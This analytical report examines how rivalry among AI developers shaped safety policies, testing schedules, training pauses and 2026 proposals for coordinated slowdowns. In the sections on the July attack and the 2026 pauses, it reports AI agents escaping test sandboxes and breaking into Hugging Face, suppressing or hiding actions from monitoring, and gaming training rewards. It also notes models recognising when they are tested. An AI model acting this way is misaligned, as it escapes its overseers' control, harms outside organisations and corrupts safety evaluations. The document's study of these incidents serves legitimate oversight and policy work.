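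Competition was still a large part of Anthropic's explanation for easing its safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is the clearest documented case of rivalry weakening a safety commitment, because the company gave rivalry as a reason at the time. Anthropic also admitted that it had difficulty meeting its own standard, which makes it less likely that it blamed competitors to hide that difficulty.

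Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises that depend on what its competitors do. The two promises that involve delay apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as models that can compress two years of AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
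- If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do as well, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these promises applies in a close race against even one careless rival, when the temptation to hurry is greatest. The appendix containing the promises was still part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

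Game theory gives some support for Anthropic's conditional promise, since companies can sustain restraint more easily when each holds back on the condition that its rival does too. But this works only if the rival can meet the condition and knows when it has. Anthropic requires strong evidence about every close competitor, so one secretive developer could release Anthropic from its promise.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, blames the companies for the race they now cite. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he says they stalled regulation for years instead of pushing to turn their voluntary promises into law. He calls Anthropic the most striking example because it had talked the most about safety. The charge of stalling regulation fits OpenAI, which opposed California's SB 1047, better than Anthropic.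 But Tegmark is right that a law would have solved the problem Anthropic describes, because it would have bound Anthropic's competitors too.

A board member defended Anthropic's new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. People bind themselves in this way because they expect to be tempted later. Anthropic dropped its old pledge before the hardest requirements applied, so nobody will know whether the company would have kept it.

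The change hasn't stopped Anthropic from pausing. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models in November. But since the change, outsiders can no longer accuse Anthropic of breaking its word if it doesn't pause.

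In return, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around Claude's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders Anthropic pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. That is some evidence that a non-binding goal can produce safety work, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it was met.

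### Looser rules that may be better rules

An earlier change to Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is to judge a revision from its wording. In October 2024 the company extended the interval between full rounds of dangerous-capability tests from three months to six. It said the old timetable had made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It had just finished one round three days late, and said the extra days had improved the results. That reason for testing half as often would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors, although the change sounds like a reduction in safety.

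On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security level so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tried to steal a model. Eight days later, it applied that level for the first time with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from many people using an unprotected model, and that the few employees capable of theft made little difference to the risk. That may be correct, but the timing is also consistent with Anthropic being unable to meet the old standard by the release date, and the published changelog doesn't show which explanation is right.

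### How the developers' rules compare

Google, Meta and xAI also published frameworks in 2025. The table gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules beside those versions.

| Developer and date | Main rule | How a rival can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards before releasing a High-capability model | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
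| Anthropic, February 2026 | Published plans and risk reports | Anthropic promises to delay only if it is well ahead or all close rivals are careful |
| Google, February 2025 | Safeguards at set levels of capability | Google's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | Stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce the risk | If a rival's model already enables the same attack, Meta's may no longer count as unique |
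| xAI, August 2025 | Maximum scores on tests, such as lying in fewer than half the cases on an honesty test | The score doesn't change with rivals' behaviour, though xAI can choose a new one |

OpenAI attaches explicit conditions to its exception, including a public announcement. Google's wording is much looser, and Meta's test could become less strict without any decision by Meta. xAI's limit is the easiest to check, but it is lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

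### Less time for testing

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported that safety staff had squeezed their tests into about a week, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The company said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

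In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had wanted to get ahead of Google's conference, and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment rated the model a medium risk for persuasion, which the company's rules permitted.

This is the best-reported case of a competitor's schedule shortening a safety test. It involves a named rival and a fixed date, two newspapers published staff accounts, and OpenAI confirmed part of the story. But the sources were unnamed, and nobody has shown that another month of testing would have changed the decision to release.

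The evidence from 2025 is less clear. On 11 April the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had only days to examine new OpenAI models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for o3. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

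Four days later, in its updated framework, OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its evaluations had to keep up. Experts would still do slower "deep dives". A model that differs only slightly from its predecessor needs less testing. Automation can also save time, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight.

But some problems take time to find. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. Models have also become harder to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Faster tests can therefore only partly replace longer ones.

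Some accounts of AI racing claim that companies have cut evaluation time by 40–60%, but the fall from six months to one week in the Financial Times report is a cut of about 96%. Any such percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which models were compared and how much staff and compute were used. Twenty people testing for one week put in as many hours as five people testing for four weeks, but they are less likely to notice a problem that emerges slowly.

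### Safety reports that came late

Developers publish safety reports, often called system cards or model cards, that describe the tests they ran and what they found. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said the model was experimental and that it would publish the card when it made the model generally available. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international safety pledge it had made in Seoul in 2024. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

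xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. The report appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the model. xAI published its final safety framework the same day, about three months after its own deadline. OpenAI has also released a model without a report. It said GPT-4.1, from April 2025, didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model.

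A late safety report doesn't prove that the testing was late. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities before its release. Perhaps staff had not finished writing up the results. Competition could explain that delay, if managers moved the same people on to the next model, but so could a small safety team or a lack of interest in publishing. xAI would probably have had the last two problems even without rivals.

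The delay still matters because customers use the model before outsiders can check how the company tested it. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, but it doesn't set a minimum time for testing.

### Emergency memos

Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared. The New York Times reported the following month that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI, and to create a "green lane" for faster reviews of whether a product was fair and ethical. This is more direct evidence about safety than OpenAI's code red of 2025, because Google's plan concerned the approval process, while OpenAI's moved staff between products. However, faster reviews may remove pointless delays as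 well as useful checks. Google had also been so cautious before ChatGPT that it could take more risk and still be careful.

In February 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on Gemini that the final race to AGI was under way and suggested they work 60 hours a week. According to The Verge, he also complained that Google couldn't keep building "nanny products" full of filters. Brin linked competition with fewer restrictions in the same memo, which is good evidence of his attitude. But filters that refuse harmless requests annoy customers, and removing those needn't make a model more dangerous.

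### Seven weeks in the lead

The lead on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that rate, a developer that finished the world's best model and tested it for six months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, could expect the lead to change three or four times in the meantime. xAI's six-week delay in reporting on Grok 4 was almost as long as the median lead.

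These figures also make Anthropic's first conditional promise less valuable. Anthropic promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, but it would rarely have such evidence in a market where leads last seven weeks. It might have that evidence if it kept a much stronger model private, because the index covers only models that Epoch can evaluate.

A change of leader on the index may also matter little commercially. The new leader could be ahead by less than the margin of error, and businesses don't change suppliers every seven weeks. Short leads should make a developer less anxious about losing the lead, since it will probably have a chance to regain it within months. They create strong pressure mainly if customers who leave don't come back, or if executives believe one of these leads will be permanent.

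### How much did competition cause?

The closest available comparison to a frontier developer without rivals is OpenAI before ChatGPT, when it had fewer serious competitors. It released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, and it finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. Its safety tests became shorter as competition increased.

But a comparison over time can't separate the effect of competition from the many other changes in those years. OpenAI learned which dangers were real. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" and says it led the company to release models gradually and learn from how people use them. OpenAI also gained paying customers, who would have wanted new models quickly even if it had had no competitors.

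Safety work also grew over the same period. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several added safeguards to new models that year because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to compute costs. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards at every stage, including isolated computer environments for models still in research. OpenAI's willingness to accept the cost of monitoring suggests that it cared about more than speed, although it did so after its own agents had broken into another company.

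Competition may even have caused some of this growth. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own.

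The evidence for a race to the top has the same weakness as the evidence for a race to the bottom. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, so OpenAI and Google might have written frameworks without Anthropic's example. Amodei's account of recruitment may also be biased, because he is a chief executive describing his own success. He concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

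Comparing releases by the same company would provide better evidence. A researcher would need to know when testing of each model began and ended, how much the model differed from the previous one, and whether a rival had scheduled a launch soon afterwards. If similar models got shorter tests just before rivals' launches, competition would be the likely reason. GPT-4o fits that pattern, but it is one case, and reporters wrote about it because something seemed to have gone wrong. Developers announce release dates but rarely say when testing began. The outside evaluators who have started working inside Anthropic could record testing dates without revealing anything about how the models work.

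## Commercial reasons to slow down or take care

Competition can also give a developer reasons to be careful. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that every developer has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace. He expected companies to face legal penalties if their models did harm, and to lose users if their models ignored what users wanted. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he gave Meta's delay as an example. If he is right, developers can slow down when they need to without an industry agreement.

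### What customers notice

Some safety faults are also product faults. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts wants the agent to do only what it was told. In September OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI would have had reason to fix both faults even if it cared only about sales.

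Zuckerberg predicts that any developer that neglects alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, will fall behind (TMTPost, *Meta扎克伯格：当安全需要时，AI实验室可自行放缓研发*). Anthropic already courts business customers by stressing safety (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

But customers mostly judge a model by how well it does their own work. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but no customer's task went wrong. Safeguards can also annoy customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the company's new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend against hackers. Customers therefore have good reason to reward reliability, but much less reason to reward precautions that protect other people.

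### Liability, insurance, reputation and staff

Liability can make a developer pay for harm to strangers, but only up to what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cause a disaster costing $5 trillion, and a precaution would lower the chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $5 billion to society but at most $1 billion to the company, so a company that considered only its own losses would not spend $2 billion on it.

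Insurers often encourage care by charging careless clients more. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, and potentially for "the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). If so, insurers won't charge careless developers more for the risk of the worst disasters. But a developer without insurance has more reason to prevent smaller accidents, because it has to pay for them itself.

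Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. Because the damage would be shared, each developer has less incentive to be careful. If an accident cost five developers $50 billion in lost sales, split evenly, the one responsible would lose only $10 billion. The other four would lose $40 billion between them, so they would have good reason to want rules that bind their rivals.

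A reputation for care can also drive away a customer. Fudan University describes Anthropic's two limits on military use as part of the company's brand, and those limits led to Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon systems.

Employees can punish a careless developer by leaving. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that he also says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger was still an employee when he spoke, and he said the company was "trying its best". To keep people like him, a developer has to convince them that it is making a serious effort,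 but it doesn't necessarily have to stop development.

### What the July attack has cost OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also calls the testing a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. The "80 known incidents" Bonta referred to are cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during tests, not confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as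 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major developer has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. Bonta's remark about OpenAI's culture is one party's accusation, so it is weak evidence that commercial pressure caused the attack. If the case goes to trial, internal messages could show whether managers knew about the weaknesses and hurried anyway.

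The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's public benefit corporation, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI takes in about every five minutes. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change how it tests models would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

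The lawsuit could also discourage candour. Part of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A developer that looked less carefully for such failures would have less to disclose. But hiding known failures is also risky, since Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in October.

That month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Each is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also plans to question senior executives under oath. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in security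 tests that end in real hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

OpenAI also had to move staff. Greg Brockman said in November that it had switched 25% of its production engineers to security work around August, TheWrap reports. Anthropic had reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in April, and its product teams stopped developing most new features for a time. Even if each of those 150 engineers cost $1 million a year, three months of their time would come to less than $40 million, and the products they didn't build were probably worth more.

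### The pauses of 2026

Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Models often use real software tools at this stage, so a badly isolated training run can affect computers outside the company.

| When (2026) | Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Changes to its RL training tasks | About a month |
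| July–August | OpenAI | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Several weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks |
| Disclosed 15 September | Meta | Release of Muse | Several months |
| September | OpenAI | Listing its shares | Until 2027 at the earliest |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
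| October | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November |
| From 30 November | Anthropic | Training of its next large model | Six weeks |

OpenAI's summer pause was partial. The company continued smaller training runs while it isolated its systems better and extended its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was still holding back some experimental runs on 1 September.

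OpenAI also delayed its Astra model, which had not taken part in the attack, because tests suggested it might be dangerously good at hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing the release of one of its models over such a concern.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days (ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), but didn't announce this until 23 October. Before resuming, it had AI agents try to escape from its research systems and fixed the flaws they found.

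On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

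Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to disclose a training pause (Nolan, 2026). It had found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. By 31 August it had resumed most reinforcement learning, but some high-risk tasks were still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring.

Anthropic's earlier freeze, in April, reveals more about pace. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it had been creating training tasks faster than its systems could check them, and that it stopped to repair its safety checks. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, such as ways for a model to earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to stop, because a model that learns to cheat is less useful to customers.

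### Did pausing cost anything?

OpenAI's revenue doesn't show a clear penalty. It grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, after growing by 18% in the second. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said enterprise revenue doubled and now makes up half the total, while consumer revenue rose by 20% (杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). Businesses therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the growth.

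OpenAI had cut prices sharply, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) notes, and its newer models had won customers. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. That is below the $13.5 billion loss in another press report, presumably because the adjusted figure leaves out some costs.

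These figures could easily hide a real cost. OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by about $3.3 billion, so a two-week delay to that growth would have cost roughly $500 million, or 5% of the quarter's sales. Nobody could separate that loss from the effects of the quarter's price cuts and new products. A pause in training also affects future models more than those already on sale, so much of the cost would come later.

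Anthropic paused some training in the same quarter, and its revenue growth fell from about 144% to 47%. This comparison doesn't show what effect the pause had on sales, and neither does the one for OpenAI, which on its own might suggest that pausing helps.

The effect on research is clearer, though the evidence comes from OpenAI, which says the stronger security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The 20% overhead of its new monitoring is a share of the compute used to run the monitored models, not of OpenAI's total compute.

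Investors reacted badly to the idea of an industry-wide slowdown. AI-related shares fell on 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei called on the industry to pace itself. But Anthropic's shares rose in November when it announced its own six-week delay. A slowdown across the industry would reduce orders for chips and data centres, whereas one developer's short delay might send customers to another. Investors who own shares across the industry therefore have more to lose from a joint slowdown.

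### The sceptical reading

Sceptics can point out that most of the training pauses followed embarrassing incidents, when managers would have needed to repair their systems anyway. The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses were much shorter than the seven weeks that a typical leading model stays ahead.

OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, while training of its most capable models was on hold. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, wrote on 29 September that the two had launched the previous week and GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. Customers who had expected GPT-6.1 in October waited two and a half to seven weeks for GPT-6.2, which came out two days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

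Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors would mind the calls to slow down. He said they might if the companies were giving up listings, extra compute and new models, but "that's not what they're saying". Anthropic had signed compute contracts worth $517 billion in the 11 months to August. OpenAI's postponed listing is also weak evidence of restraint, because a private company can train models as quickly as a public one if investors keep funding it.

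The sceptics are right that these pauses didn't stop the race, but some of the evidence fits their view poorly. OpenAI delayed Astra because of what the model could do, not an accident it had caused. Anthropic froze its training tasks months before it disclosed any break-ins. In February it had also discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of cheating. Zuckerberg described Meta's delay as time for extra testing, not as a response to an accident. A developer holding back a finished, profitable model for months while a rival overtook it would be better evidence of restraint.

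### Does one careful developer make others careful?

Several events in 2026 tested Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which a safety practice that attracts customers or job candidates pushes competitors to match it.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Anthropic says this prompted it to check old tests of its own models for escapes, and it reported three incidents on 30 July. Because Anthropic named the cause, this is unusually good evidence that one developer's action changed another's. But Anthropic was learning from a competitor's accident rather than copying a practice that was winning customers. It then asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to isolate the tests and monitor them in real time. If those organisations also work for other developers, these precautions could spread further.

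Developers may also have copied one another's limits on access. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic said in April it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of the danger of cyberattacks. In September OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example or reached the same decision because it faced the same danger.

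Outside evaluation is a stronger case. After Anthropic promised in September to host embedded evaluators, OpenAI said it would do the same. In November OpenAI announced that it was bringing in researchers from METR and Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models. But it made the announcement on the day California sued, so legal pressure may have contributed.

Anthropic's old promise to stop training without adequate safeguards spread less widely. Meta's framework also says it will stop development in some circumstances, and OpenAI's requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous models, so gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), an anonymous blog post, goes too far when it claims that no other developer made such a promise. But rivals didn't push one another towards a firmer promise, and Anthropic withdrew its own in February.

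Zuckerberg says Meta uses most of its computing power to serve users rather than to advance its own AI systems, and suggests that other developers could guarantee the same. This suits Meta, which has billions of users, but would be hard for others to copy. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about two-thirds of its compute budget on training, research and its own use of Claude, so it would have to cut that work sharply or buy far more compute for customers. So far, developers have more readily copied practices that take little money or effort, or that protect their own systems, than practices that could lose them the lead.

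AI developers also can't copy each other's approaches to safety if they don't know what those approaches are. When an interviewer asked Sam Altman on 18 November whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing."

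## Agreements to slow down together

Companies that know so little about each other's work can't easily agree to slow down, because none could tell whether the others had kept their word. In 2026, employees, executives and governments all proposed ways to manage the pace of AI development, but most of the proposals lacked something a company would need before it could safely slow down.

### What an agreement has to contain

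An agreement to slow down needs a measurable limit. Inspectors can check a cap on training compute fairly easily because large data centres are hard to hide, but the cap becomes less restrictive as developers learn to do more with the same chips. A cap on capability tracks the danger more closely but relies on tests, and newer models often recognise when they are being tested. A waiting period is the simplest to check because it needs only start and end dates.

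Somebody also has to check compliance, and the expected penalty for cheating has to exceed the profit. Suppose several developers agree to a three-month pause, and one that cheats would earn an extra $2 billion a month, or $6 billion in total. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty has to exceed $12 billion. If they have a 90% chance, about $6.7 billion is enough. The penalty could be a fine or a regulator's ban on selling the model.

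Finally, the agreement has to cover every rival that could take the lead during the pause. A three-month pause has to include a company that is two months behind, but it can leave out one that is two years behind without much effect.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme of this kind. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses the related work, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work too. They resume once their safeguards meet a set standard. In one version a single auditor tests everyone's models, so rivals don't have to inspect each other.

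The table compares the main proposals of 2026 with the four requirements.

| Proposal | Limit on speed | Verification | Cost of breach | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | None, but asks for tools to set one | Part of the tools it asks for | None | No company is bound |
| Amodei's plan, September | Left for developers and governments to agree | Embedded evaluators | Depends on governments | Developers in democracies first, then other countries |
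| US–China dialogue, September | None | A channel for reporting incidents | None | Two governments |
| White House Accord, September | None | Outside auditors | None in law | Nvidia and five American developers |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | A wait of 60 to 90 days, plus capability thresholds | Embedded evaluators and compulsory tests | A regulator could block training or release | All American frontier developers |

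### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, staff at the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories did not ask for a pause. They argued that no company or country could slow down alone (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

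OpenAI also backed the effort as a company. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it said AI might one day advance so fast that the world would have to pace it.

The letter is not binding, but a company is somewhat easier to trust when its chief scientist has publicly asked for a way to slow development. That trust would help developers in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, which is the term Axios uses in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

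### Amodei's three steps and his rivals' replies

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers had to start slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety work. His plan has three steps:

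- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

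Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow development. The limits in the second step could apply to training compute, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would host evaluators too. Demis Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Musk's version would leave much of the danger in place, because a developer can use an unreleased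 model to build the next one, which is what worries Amodei most.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg thinks each developer can slow down by itself when it needs to, and he told developers to police themselves without a cartel. If Meta stayed out of an agreement to slow down, the other developers would have to decide whether Meta was close enough behind them to undermine it.

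### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could make a future limit believable, because a developer would find it harder to hide a training run from them than from its rivals. Bank supervisors already work similarly inside some large banks.

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to bring in evaluators. But Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A developer has a legitimate reason to keep its training methods from people who may also work inside a competitor, but an evaluator would look for signs of cheating in those same methods.

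According to Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's plan, METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speedup to AI doing AI research. Anthropic reportedly redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Rivals could still rely on METR's conclusion if METR saw the unredacted evidence, but they would have to trust its judgement.

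That trust depends partly on who pays the evaluators. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. This is the same problem as in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The magazine also reports that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. This tie gives rivals a good reason to want a say in who inspects Anthropic, though it doesn't show that METR has been lenient with the company.

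### The White House Accord and the talks with China

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Even Meta signed, probably because the accord doesn't limit speed and has no legal force. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it might anger him, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much that can harm a company. But any penalty would depend on Trump's priorities, and he opposes a slowdown, so he probably wouldn't punish a company for moving too fast.

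American developers cite China more often than any other country as a reason not to wait. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Reuters. The channel might stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack. It could also get the two sides used to sharing information, which they would need to do before either could verify that the other was keeping to a limit.

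Amodei welcomed the hotline, but China's reaction to his September essay was hostile. The state-run newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted by Alberto. Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to chips, so Chinese leaders have some reason to doubt that a joint slowdown would treat both countries equally.

### A legal speed limit

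In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed putting pacing into law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the proposal would require frontier developers to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and again before release. A government agency or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on compute, but would leave a qualified agency to set them.

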